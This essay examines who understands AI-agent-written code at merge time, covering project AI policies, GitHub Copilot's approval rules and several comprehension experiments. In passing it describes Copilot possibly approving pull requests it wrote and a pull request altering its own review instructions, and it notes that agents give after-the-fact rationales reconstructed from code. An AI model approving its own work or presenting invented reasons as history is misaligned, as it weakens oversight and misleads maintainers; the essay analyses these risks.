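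The imbalance makes sense because maintainers wrote the policies to deal with too many poor submissions from outside, and had little reason to regulate themselves. But a project can strictly require contributors to explain their code and still merge a change that its approver could not explain.

### What a maintainer can enforce

An LLVM maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks the policy can paste in a standard reply asking the submitter to explain why it deserves a review. If the change doesn't improve, moderators can lock the conversation. The maintainer doesn't have to prove that AI wrote the code or that the submitter doesn't understand it. This makes the rule usable, but applying it depends on judgement, and LLVM acknowledges in the policy that nobody can weigh a contribution's value objectively.

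It is much harder to check whether submitters understand their code, because they can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot and post the answer. A participant in the final RFC thread assumed that "human in the loop" ruled this out, and thought it worse than admitting ignorance because it wastes more of the reviewer's time. LLVM's policy discourages the practice but offers no way to detect it. Of the 281 policies that Hora and colleagues studied, 78 ban AI from comments, discussions or reviews. The database project DuckDB, for example, may hide comments that its maintainers believe an AI wrote. The maintainers have to rely on their own judgment, so an honest contributor who writes stiffly or uses a translation tool may seem more suspicious than someone who edits a chatbot's reply.

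Generated answers can still help the approver. Suppose the shop's approver asks what happens if the provider charges the card but its reply is lost. The submitter passes the question to the agent, which identifies the risk of a double charge and adds an idempotency key. The approver now knows about the risk, and customers are better protected from it. But the approver still doesn't know whether the submitter could deal with the next fault. Review questions are therefore better for improving the approver's own understanding than for testing the submitter's.

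A contributor whom Savva quotes suspected that checking whether a pull request meets the policy often takes nearly as long as a full review. If so, the policy saves time mainly when it deters people from submitting, or when a maintainer feels entitled to close a pull request early. Even when AI use is known, people can disagree about whether it broke the rules, as participants did publicly after LLVM merged a change with undisclosed AI use.

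*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) distinguishes declaring an intention from enforcing it. To enforce a policy, a project has to specify what evidence it requires, what the contributor must confirm and what will block a merge. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), a study of 67 projects, found several such requirements. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste in the logs of their local test runs. The monitoring tool Jaeger limits how many pull requests a new contributor may have open at once, and the machine-learning library PyTorch requires an existing issue for each one. A maintainer can check any of these in seconds, but a submitter can meet them all without understanding the code, since code can pass its tests even if the submitter doesn't know how it works. A comprehension gate, where contributors answer questions about their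 code, would test understanding directly, but they could use AI to generate those answers too.

In practice, projects mostly rely on penalties. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI submissions, of which 91 were closing pull requests and 39 were banning or blocking users. Neither they nor Yang and colleagues measured whether contributors obey the policies. Hora and colleagues cite a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich that links the adoption of AI policies to more disclosure and richer exchanges during review. More disclosure helps an approver decide how closely to look, but richer exchanges are harder to interpret because a chatbot can write long, detailed replies for someone who has not read the code.

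## What is lost when no person wrote the code?

Projects that require submitters to explain their code are trying to secure an understanding that used to come from writing it. A developer who wrote the shop's payment retry by hand would have had to decide which failures to retry, how many times to try and how long to wait. They might still have missed the double charge, but an approver could have asked someone who had spent an afternoon on the problem what would happen if a reply was lost. The developer would probably still have remembered the function when a customer complained months later.

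### What reviewers learned from authors

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird described how this exchange worked at Microsoft, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched 17 people from 16 product teams review changes, then interviewed them. They sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

Reviewers said the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. Questions and answers about what a change meant were the second most common kind of comment. Some reviewers found the written descriptions unhelpful, and interviewees said they went to talk to the author in person 20% to 40% of the time.

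Familiarity with the code also affected reviews. Of the programmers surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. People often get to know a file by working on it, so the author of one change becomes a good reviewer for the next. If agents write most of the changes to a file, fewer people will get to know it that way.

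Review also spread knowledge from author to reviewer. All but one of the interviewees brought this up without prompting, and one manager hoped that review would produce "backup developers" for areas that only one or two experts understood. But in the survey, only 8% of programmers ranked knowledge transfer as their main reason for reviewing, while 44% ranked finding defects first. The review comments offer little direct evidence of learning, since only 12 of the 570 pointed an author to something to read, and a reviewer who learns by reading the code leaves no comment about it.

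Rigby and Bird (2013), in *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices*, tried to measure how much review spreads knowledge of code. For five projects at Google and Microsoft, they counted the files each developer had changed, then added the files the developer had only reviewed. The median developer on Google's Chromium OS had changed 24 files and reviewed 38, for a total of 43 distinct files because some were in both groups. Across the projects, review increased the number of files a developer knew about by 66% to 150%.

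"Knew about" overstates what some reviewers knew, because the count includes files they only glanced at. Taken at face value, the figures are fairly reassuring about agents, since a Chromium OS developer who stopped writing code but reviewed as much as before would still know about most of the same files. But those reviewers could ask an author when they got stuck, and the count doesn't measure how much of their knowledge came from the answers.

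### Naur's argument that the theory lives in people

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge, a theory of how the program handles some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, in which people have a theory of something if they can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

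According to Naur, someone with the theory of a program knows at least three things that its documents cannot fully convey. They can say which part of the world each piece of code corresponds to, and what the program leaves out. At the shop, they would know that a timeout means a payment may or may not have gone through. They can also say why each part is the way it is, such as why the team chose a loop over a queue. And when someone asks for a new feature, they can see which existing feature it resembles and add it in a way that fits the program. If the shop began to accept gift cards, they would know whether a failed gift card payment is the same problem as a failed card payment.

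Naur's main evidence is a case in which group B wanted to extend a good compiler, written by group A, to handle a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation and extensive written design discussions, and could ask group A for advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already offered, even though the documentation discussed it at length. The additions would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A spotted the problem instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but the many additions around it had made it ineffective.

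His second case is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The maker's programmers, who had worked with it since the design stage, diagnosed faults almost entirely from memory and the annotated code. Programmers at the sites where it ran had the documentation and full guidance but regularly got stuck on problems the maker's programmers could easily clear up.

These are two cases from experience, without a comparison group, and the first is less bleak than Naur's conclusion. Group B did build the compiler it wanted, and the documents were far from useless, though they were inadequate for some important decisions.

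Naur went on to say that a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and that it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results, so people notice the death only when they need a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, but he also warned that an attempt would be costly and might produce a different theory from the original. The warning is easier to believe, because programmers do learn to work on code whose authors have left, and they form their own theory of it.

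A coding agent that changes an existing program is in much the same position as group B. It can read all the code and documents, and its change may work, but the change may also duplicate an existing mechanism. Suppose the shop already had a function that calls outside services and retries safely by sending an idempotency key with each attempt. An approver who knew the codebase as well as group A knew its compiler would see at once that the new loop should have used that function, but someone who had studied only the seven new lines would not.

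So an approver who has the theory can make up for an author who lacks it. But today's approvers mostly got their theories by writing code, and it isn't clear that approving changes will be enough to keep those theories current or give new colleagues their own. Naur thought newcomers learn a program by working closely with people who already know it, much as they would learn an instrument.

Naur would have denied that an agent could have a theory. He held that recognising a new demand as similar to an old one takes judgement that nobody can write down as rules. But a language model doesn't work from written rules either, so this argument doesn't settle the matter. By Ryle's test, an agent that can change the code, explain it and answer questions about it has at least part of a theory. However, a later session can use what the agent worked out about the shop's payments only if a record of it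 survives and that session reads it.

### How many people know the change?

A simple way to see the loss is to count the people who could explain a change at all four levels on the day it merges without first working it out from the code.

| Arrangement | People whose names are on the change | People who know the change |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes the code and a colleague reviews it carefully | Two | Two |
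| An agent writes the code, the requester reads it and a second person reviews it | Two | Two at best |
| An agent writes the code and the requester is the only approver | One | One at best |
| An agent writes the code and an automated reviewer approves it | One, if a person requested the change | None, unless the requester chose to read it |

The first two arrangements can produce the same count, but in different ways. An author learns about the code by writing it, while a requester has to decide to read the agent's code, and only experiments can show how much people take in from such reading. The requester does have the advantage of knowing why the shop wanted the change, which a human author working from a two-line ticket may know less about.

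A careless approval also does more damage when an agent wrote the code. If a colleague approves a person's change without understanding it, the number of people who understand the code falls from two to one, and the approver can still ask the author questions. But if the requester never read the agent's retry code and the colleague trusted the requester, the pull request has two people's names on it and nobody knows what the code does when a reply goes missing.

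Similar review rates can hide a difference in how many people know the code. In the public repositories that Agarwal and colleagues studied, more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had dropped to roughly the level for human-written ones, about 14%. This is an improvement, but a human-written change merged without review still has an author who knows it, while an agent-written one may have nobody who does, unless the requester read it without leaving a record on GitHub. The requester is often the only person who examines an agent's change.

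The lack of a human author may not matter until the code breaks. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, asks how the engineer on call will debug the code at 2 AM if the person who submitted it can't explain why it works. He regards review as a way for teams to share knowledge, and thinks this fails when people submit code they don't understand. Even a diligent reviewer can't learn about the code from a submitter who doesn't understand it. Such changes add to what developers call comprehension debt, the gap between what people understand of a codebase and what they need to know to maintain it.

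### Whose approval GitHub counts

Few teams count how many people understand a change. GitHub can enforce a minimum number of approvals, but its rules about agents have changed several times. In July 2025, according to GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot*, developers could not approve a pull request they had started by assigning an issue to Copilot. They can now approve it, but GitHub doesn't count their approval towards the required number.

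The rule treats the requester as a kind of author. In an organization that requires one approval, it replaces the third arrangement in the table with the second, but it can't ensure that either person reads the code.

Until recently, the second reviewer also had to be a person. Copilot could review a pull request, but as late as July 2026, GitHub's instructions said it could only leave comments, not approve. In September, GitHub announced a public preview of Copilot approvals in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*. These approvals are off by default, but an administrator can turn them on for an organisation or a single repository, and can limit them to certain files. According to GitHub, Copilot's approval then satisfies the requirement just as a teammate's would. If someone pushes new commits afterwards, the approval lapses and Copilot has to review again.

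It is less clear whether Copilot may approve a change it wrote. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests opened by its own cloud agent, which had previously received only limited reviews. The terms for approvals make no exception for these pull requests, but they don't expressly allow Copilot to approve them. If no unstated restriction applies, the shop could set up its repository so that Copilot writes the payment retry and Copilot's approval lets it merge. The approval of the developer who asked for the change wouldn't count, even if they had read every line and checked with the payment provider.

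This looks perverse if the purpose of approval is to make sure that somebody knows the code, but it makes more sense if the purpose is to get a second opinion. A requester who has talked an agent through a problem may share its blind spots, and a fresh review might catch what both of them missed. But a review by the same company's product is a weaker second opinion than a colleague's, because the models that write and review the code may make similar mistakes. The review also isn't fully separate from the changes, because Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch that contains them. A pull request can therefore alter the instructions for its own review, which GitHub presents as a way to try out new instructions before merging them.

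Cursor, a competing coding tool, may set a different limit. In July 2026, a user posted a thread on its forum titled *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*. It's unclear from one complaint whether this was a policy or a fault.

GitHub advises users to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, and teams can make that compulsory for chosen files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting, available since February 2026, that lets them require approvals from a particular team, such as two from the security team for any change to the login code. The shop could require a payments engineer's approval for every change in its payment folder, and not count Copilot's approvals there, so that the right person would at least see the change.

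### Can the agent answer for the code instead?

Many developers would reply that an agent is easier to question than a human author ever was. It doesn't go on holiday or mind being asked the same thing twice. After Copilot opens a pull request, anyone with write access can ask it for changes in a comment, and GitHub notes that a new session on the same pull request remembers context from the last one. (Copilot's review tool is less forthcoming. It doesn't see replies to its comments, so nobody can argue with it there.)

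Agents can also leave better records than people do. A person's reasoning usually goes unrecorded, apart from a commit message and perhaps a few review comments. With an agent, the team can keep the prompt, which records what the requester wanted, and the session log, which may show what the agent read, which commands it ran and which options it discussed. The team can also ask for a design note before the agent writes any code. Bacchelli and Bird mention earlier research at Microsoft by Sutherland and Venolia, who found that review conversations are largely explanations of the reasons for a design. Some of that conversation now takes place between a requester and an agent, and a saved log could preserve it word for word.

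Naur's compiler story is a reason not to expect too much of records, since group B had the written design discussions and still misunderstood the compiler's design. But an agent can reread every document before every change, which no human team would do. Whether that is enough to avoid group B's mistakes depends on agents' abilities, which we can't judge from a 1985 story.

Unlike a saved record, a later explanation may be reconstructed from the code alone. Suppose nobody kept the log, and months after the merge a maintainer asks an agent why the payment code retries in a loop. The agent reads the function and replies that a loop gives the customer an answer during the same visit and needs no new infrastructure. Both reasons are true and good, but they may have had nothing to do with the original choice, because the agent in the new session has only the code and works backwards from it.

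A team could check how reliable such an answer is by showing one fresh session the loop and asking why the code uses it, then showing another session a version with a queue and asking the same question. If both give equally confident reasons, the explanation depends on the code shown and reveals nothing about how anyone made the decision. Asking several sessions about the same code is a weaker check, because agreement might only mean that the same model makes the same guess each time. Disagreement would still show that the reason can't be recovered from the code.

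The maintainer can learn more from the log. They might find that the requester ruled out new infrastructure, in which case the reason came from a person and the maintainer can ask whether it still holds. Or they might find that the agent went straight to the loop without mentioning a queue. Any comparison of the two that an agent offers later is then new, however sensible it sounds. Even a full log may omit things that influenced the model, but an engineer's recollection may also be incomplete, and people invent tidy reasons for old decisions.

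An approver often doesn't need the true history. To decide whether to merge the loop, they need to know whether there are good reasons for it now, and they can check the agent's reasons against the code and the business. A regenerated explanation is usable for this if the approver treats it as an argument to test. A participant on the Cursor forum gave similar advice about an agent's summary of its own work, saying that people should treat it as "a map, not a check".

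The history matters when the reason for a choice was a fact that was never recorded in the code. Suppose a maintainer wants to shorten the one-second pause before the second payment attempt. An agent may explain that the pause protects the provider from a flood of repeated requests, since that is the usual purpose of such pauses. But the requester may have got the figure from the provider's engineers, and a shorter pause would get the shop blocked. Or the agent may have chosen one second because it is a common default, and the maintainer could safely halve it. The code is identical in both cases, so the maintainer can't tell which is true by reading it. A human author could have said, "I just picked a number." Without a human author to ask, the maintainer needs a log, a note from the time, or an answer from the provider.

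## How well do people understand code that an AI wrote for them?

If the person who requested the retry still works at the shop, the maintainer can ask them where the one-second pause came from. Whether they can answer depends on how much they learned about the code while the AI wrote it. Since late 2025, several research groups have studied this kind of learning by having people program with and without AI and then testing them on the code. People generally understood AI-written code less well than code they had written themselves. The gap ranged from negligible to very large, depending on what the researchers asked and how people had used the AI.

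### Planted errors in three kinds of code

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) came closest to comparing an author, a requester and a fresh reviewer. Its 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. Each received three tasks, each calling for a single method (a named block of code that does one job): removing the last line break from a piece of text, turning percentages into grades, and calculating invoices for different kinds of customer.

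Every participant wrote one of the methods by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the description of the third. Both finished methods had to pass the researchers' tests. The participants didn't yet know that the study was about comprehension, so they had no special reason to study the code.

The researchers then planted four errors in each participant's two methods, for instance by turning a plus into a minus or shifting a number by one. They planted five in a ready-made solution to the remaining task, which the participant had never seen. Participants searched all three pieces of code for errors, using only the task description and an example.

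| | Code they wrote | Code they produced with a chatbot | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated seconds per error found | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of their markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. The raw averages are longer (37.1, 60.4 and 108.5 seconds) but fall in the same order. The difference between chatbot code and unseen code is very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between self-written and chatbot code barely meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.043), so its size is uncertain.

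On these small tasks, the chatbot saved participants almost ten minutes. They programmed for an average of 14 minutes 31 seconds with it and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it, and spent only half a minute longer searching the chatbot code for errors. But they missed one error in five in the chatbot code, compared with about one in nine in their own.

Participants did better on their own code partly because they remembered it. They said they had remembered the original code for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own work, and for 34.3% of those they found in the chatbot's code. Someone who remembers typing "less than or equal to" will notice "less than" without working out what the method should do. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as comprehension. Recall would help the shop if somebody later broke the payment code by accident, but it would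 not expose the double charge, because that fault was there from the start and the function would look the way its author remembered it.

Participants who relied more on the chatbot were much slower to find errors. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the final code came from the chatbot and how much of the task description participants had pasted into their prompts. Ten participants said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially, and one recalled thinking "tests pass, zap, done". Screen recordings showed no obvious increase in testing or debugging when people used the chatbot, so they don't seem to have used the saved time to check the code.

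### Questions about a website that an agent built

A chatbot user still has to copy code into place and fit it to the rest of the program, but a coding agent does both. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects users' understanding of the code. They gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a tic-tac-toe variant on a five-by-five board. Half had an agent running on GPT-4.1 that edited their files and let them accept or reject the edits. The other half had a chatbot that only explained syntax and supplied generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

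The agent users built more complete games in less time. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it, though some questions showed an excerpt. Agent users scored much lower overall. The gap between the two groups' averages was more than 0.8 times the typical spread of scores (Cohen's d above 0.80), which researchers conventionally call large.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
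|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% | 1.87 |
| What does this piece of your code do? | 63.0% | 86.0% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% | 0.03 |

A student who guessed on the snippet question would be right half the time, so the agent users barely recognised their own code. This matters little for an approval, since an approver has the code on screen and doesn't need to recognise it. The results on questions about the code's purpose are more worrying, because those questions showed students the code and agent users still scored 23 points lower.

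The two groups did equally well on the questions about changes, which come closest to testing whether people can foresee consequences. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, though neither group got more than three-quarters of them right. The questions were also narrow. For example, one asked what would happen if someone renamed the element that displays the game's status but left the rest of the site alone. Questions about a board game don't test whether a developer would foresee the double charge.

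Students then had 20 minutes, without the agent, to add a way to win by taking all four corners, colour the symbols and provide a reset button. The former agent users did about as well as the others. According to the researchers' analysis, the agent users' more complete starting code helped them about as much as their weaker understanding of it held them back. The researchers couldn't randomly assign how well students understood their code, so this explanation is less certain than the test scores. If it is right, a team's understanding of its code could decline for some time before its next few tasks took longer.

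Review habits were also associated with understanding. Sending a new prompt automatically accepted the agent's previous edits, and students who at least once did this without reviewing them averaged 61.5% on the questions. Those who at least once accepted edits file by file averaged 77.7%. The groups had only six and seven students, respectively, and the second group had also scored higher on an earlier web programming quiz, though the association remained after the researchers adjusted for quiz scores. The students who accepted edits file by file still scored below the average for students who had written their own code.

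Students who knew more about web programming built better games if they used a chatbot, but not if they used an agent, because nearly every agent user's game worked well. Yet prior knowledge predicted comprehension on the quiz in both groups. An approver who sees a working change from an agent user therefore learns little about whether that person understands it.

### Answering with the code on screen

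In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues studied 69 participants, 14 of them professional developers. Each person had up to 75 minutes for each of two tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote questions about each person's code, and the researchers removed the trivial and meaningless ones. Participants could consult their code while answering, which is more like a review discussion than answering from memory.

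Participants completed a median of 84% of the task with AI and 35% without it, but their median score on questions about the code was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for the task and the person, the researchers estimated that using AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range of one to eleven. The true gap in understanding may be wider, because so many people got full marks on code they wrote by hand that the questions couldn't measure how much more they knew.

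On average, people who had used AI switched between the questions and the code more than twice as often as those who hadn't, partly because they had more code to search. They could look up much of what the code's author would have known, which may be why the gap was so much smaller than in Balepur and colleagues' experiment.

Looking things up did not always work. Master's students who wrote a test suite from scratch, the task where AI helped most, scored an average of 55% with AI and 93% without. Only a dozen students did this task, so the exact figures are uncertain. Undergraduates, whose tasks left them fewer design choices, averaged 82% with AI and 85% without. The professionals also scored lower with AI, which suggests that experience does not remove the problem.

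Some questions were about rationale, including one about how the participant's code compared dates and why they had chosen that approach. But people can work out a good reason from the code afterwards, as an agent can, so a high score doesn't prove that the participant made the choice or even noticed there was a choice to make.

### Learning a library or a codebase

An approver also draws on knowledge beyond the change, such as how a library behaves. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 developers, most of them junior, were asked to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that was unfamiliar to them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. All knew that they would take a quiz afterward, and nobody could use AI for it.

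The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, an effect size of 0.74. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic, whose fellows programme hosted the research, reports that the gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. Some participants in Oertel and colleagues' study gave the same explanation, saying they knew where to look because they had made the mistakes themselves.

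This experiment tested knowledge of a library, not of the code each person had produced, and the shop needs both kinds of knowledge. A developer who had struggled with the provider's documentation might have read about repeated requests, but one whose agent got the call working at once would have had less reason to open it.

Two smaller studies of unfamiliar codebases found no clear difference in comprehension with and without AI. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to a 3,818-line web application, first without GitHub Copilot and then with it. With Copilot, they finished the opening task in half the time and passed an average of 7.2 tests instead of 4.2. Their comprehension scores were 48% with Copilot and 52% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The students already knew the application by the time they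 used Copilot, which should have raised their second score, though fatigue may have lowered it.

In Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues' *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), 21 students added user registration to a shopping site with nearly 250 files. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 59% on comprehension, and the others scored 62%. With so few students, the true difference is uncertain. A rough calculation from the spread of the scores puts it between about 20 points in favour of AI and about 25 points against it, so the gap could be as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

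Both studies still show that people can produce working code without understanding the codebase. One student in Qiao and colleagues' study passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution, then scored poorly on comprehension.

### Using AI and still understanding the code

In each of these studies, some people used AI and understood the code well. Four of Shen and Tamkin's participants had the assistant write all the code and averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others also had it generate the code but then asked questions about it, and they averaged 86%. Seven asked only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%. The contrast between the first two groups is interesting because both started with generated code, but two people are far too few to establish that asking questions afterwards improves understanding.

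Qiao and colleagues found a similar pattern in their screen recordings of students using Copilot. After changing the code, students with higher comprehension scores went back to look at it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the others. They also spent less time reading Copilot's replies (8% versus 24%). Reading an AI's answer seems to be a poor substitute for seeing how the new lines fit into the program.

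Alakmeh and colleagues sorted their students into three types. Eight, including three who had no access to AI, were "AI-steered", meaning they let the AI lead or floundered without it. They averaged 36% on comprehension, and none completed a similar follow-up task without AI. Ten students who made sure they understood the system before changing it averaged 76%, and three who could do the whole job alone averaged 73%. But the researchers used the comprehension answers in sorting the students, so the AI-steered group's low scores partly reflect how the group was defined.

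None of these comparisons proves that better habits cause better understanding. Capable or curious people may ask more questions, but they might score higher even without asking them. To test whether the habits themselves help, researchers would have to assign them at random, for example by making half the participants question the AI about its code before continuing.

Understanding also took time, so a requester with a deadline has good reason to skip asking questions about the code. The two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who asked questions took 24 minutes, about as long as people without AI, while those who delegated everything to the AI took 19.5. Of the ten students in Alakmeh and colleagues' study who insisted on understanding first, only three finished the registration task.

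People have some sense of when they understand AI-generated code less well. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), about 64% of students agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Survey respondents in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they programmed with AI. Oertel and colleagues asked 33 participants to rate how well they understood the method they wrote themselves and the one they produced with a chatbot. Eighteen rated both the same, 12 rated their own code higher and three rated the chatbot code higher. Participants who gave higher ratings tended to find the errors faster.

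This mildly supports the explanation rule, since a conscientious submitter can often tell when they don't understand something. But these participants had nothing to lose by admitting confusion, unlike a submitter who wants a change merged.

### Where the requester stands between author and reviewer

Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that a person who requests code from a chatbot understands it better than a new reviewer does, but less well than an author understands their own code. By some measures, the requester is closer to the author. Familiarity with the chatbot's code closed about 60% of the gap between unseen and self-written code in errors found, and more than 80% of the gap in time. GitHub does not count a requester's approval, which ensures a second opinion but excludes the person who probably knows the code best.

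Suppose two people check the same code and miss errors independently, each at the rate found in the experiment. An author and a fresh reviewer would together miss about 4% of the errors, a requester and a fresh reviewer about 7%, and a requester alone 20%. On these figures, replacing the author with a requester adds far fewer missed errors than dropping the reviewer. Real pairs would miss more, because an error that is hard for one person to find is usually hard for the other, and because the participants knew there were errors to find. Approvers don't know this and may not look as hard.

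The calculation also depends on the requester having handled the code. Oertel and colleagues' participants had to prompt a chatbot, judge its replies and put the code in place, and the chatbot often needed correcting. In ten trial attempts, it never produced a working grade calculator from the task description alone. A requester gets no such practice when an agent does the job correctly the first time. Balepur and colleagues studied an agent, but they didn't compare its users with people seeing the code for the first time. A requester who never opens the files may know what the shop wanted and little else about the change. In that case, a new reviewer who reads the code will soon know it better than the requester does.

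All of these experiments used models that are now old or modest. Oertel and colleagues ran a compressed version of Qwen3-32B, a model small enough to host themselves, and the others mostly used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or Copilot. Better models could raise or lower people's understanding. Code from better models needs less correction, so people may engage with it less, but it may also be closer to what a developer expects and so easier to follow.

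Most participants were students, and the work took minutes or a couple of hours. A person can reread everything they produced in a task that small, but a developer who merges agent-written changes every day for a year cannot. In Oertel and colleagues' study, three participants who noticed little or no difference expected one to appear in larger tasks.

The tests also came soon after the work, when authors remember most. The shop's maintainer will ask about the pause months later, when someone who had written the function by hand might have forgotten the details too. The gap in understanding between author and requester could then be smaller than in the experiments, or it could be larger if people forget individual lines but remember the problems they struggled with. To find out, researchers would have to test the same participants on the same code again after several months.

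## What is comprehension debt, and must it be repaid?

A developer who merges one agent-written function without fully understanding it usually loses little. The experiments in which people understood AI-written code less well than their own involved a few hours' work at most. But a team that merges such changes every day for a year may end up with a program that nobody can explain. This lack of understanding is the team's comprehension debt. The name suggests that the team must eventually make up for it, which is true of some code but not all.

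### Three definitions

Oertel and colleagues recount that Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe teams that save time by releasing immature code and risk slow, difficult development later. Programmers now call this technical debt. In *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, Ahmad (2026) credits the term "comprehension debt" to Jason Gorman, who used it in a September 2025 blog post. Gorman argued that a team producing code faster than it can understand it will have to catch up when it needs to debug or change the code.

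*Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) defines the debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone understands. Ahmad defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its codebase and what the team needs to know to maintain and change it. If the shop's developers vibe code a prototype for one demonstration and then delete it, they take on a lot of debt by Osmani's definition but almost none by Ahmad's. Ahmad's definition is more useful to an approver because it allows for code that nobody needs to understand.

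Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, prefers the term "cognitive debt". *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) uses it for a team's gradual loss of the shared understanding needed to change a system safely. She doesn't expect anyone to understand the whole system. A developer who knows nothing about payments adds little to the debt if they know which colleague understands the payment code. Other researchers use the same term for a decline in one person's mental engagement and skills.

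Storey separates cognitive debt from "intent debt", which is the lack of an up-to-date record of a system's goals, constraints and reasons. The shop's payment retry could involve technical, cognitive and intent debt. If the shop already had a function that retries calls safely, the agent's loop duplicates it, which is technical debt. If nobody on the team knows that a timeout can follow a successful charge, that is cognitive debt. If nobody wrote down where the one-second pause came from, that is intent debt. The team can remove the duplication later, but it may never learn where the pause came from. Storey warns that it is best to record reasons when making a decision, and that recovering them later is sometimes impossible.

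### Clean code and passing tests

In an entrepreneurship course that Storey taught, one student team reached a point in the seventh or eighth week where they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to work together. The code may also have been messy, so the case doesn't isolate the cause, but it shows how easily a team can mistake comprehension debt for technical debt.

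Technical debt is in the code, where tools can look for it. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) searched for it in 302,600 AI-written commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. No such search could measure comprehension debt, because a repository doesn't record what people know. If a team's only payments engineer resigns, the team's comprehension debt rises even though the code hasn't changed.

Good code can therefore carry a large comprehension debt. The retry function is short and readable, and its tests pass. A tool that looks for badly structured code would flag little in it, yet the team may not know how the function can charge a customer twice. Osmani thinks clean code and passing tests make the problem worse by giving people false confidence.

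### How the debt builds up

Ahmad's evidence comes from 621 diary entries that 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden wrote during an eight-week software project. Teams of four to six built an app with features such as mood tracking, step counting and a leaderboard. The students could use any AI tools, and most often mentioned ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and GitHub Copilot.

Ahmad identifies four ways in which the debt grew. Some students committed code without knowing why it worked, and one of them later struggled with even the simplest syntax when trying to change it. Others pasted fragments into a chatbot that couldn't see the rest of the project, then had trouble adapting its output. Some relied on AI for so long that they put less effort into reading documentation and working through errors themselves. Some knew too little to notice when the AI was wrong, so its mistakes went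 unnoticed until the app ran. The first three make the fourth more likely, because students who learn less become worse at checking the AI's work.

AI also helped some students understand more. They asked it to explain code or identify problems, and one student rewrote the generated code and made sure to understand it before using it.

The diaries didn't count towards grades, so students had less reason to make themselves look good. Still, these are self-reports from one course, and Ahmad illustrates the patterns with quotations instead of counting them. Coding agents can now read the whole repository, so their code is more likely to fit. But this also removes an obstacle to using code without understanding it. One student had remarked that ChatGPT's code was hard to fit into the project without that understanding.

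Professionals describe a similar process on a larger scale. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build software engineering agents, and surveyed another 80. Most of the interviewees also use such agents in their own work. One said that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. The same person had also found a thousand lines in two places because the agent had not removed the old version, so readers had to understand both.

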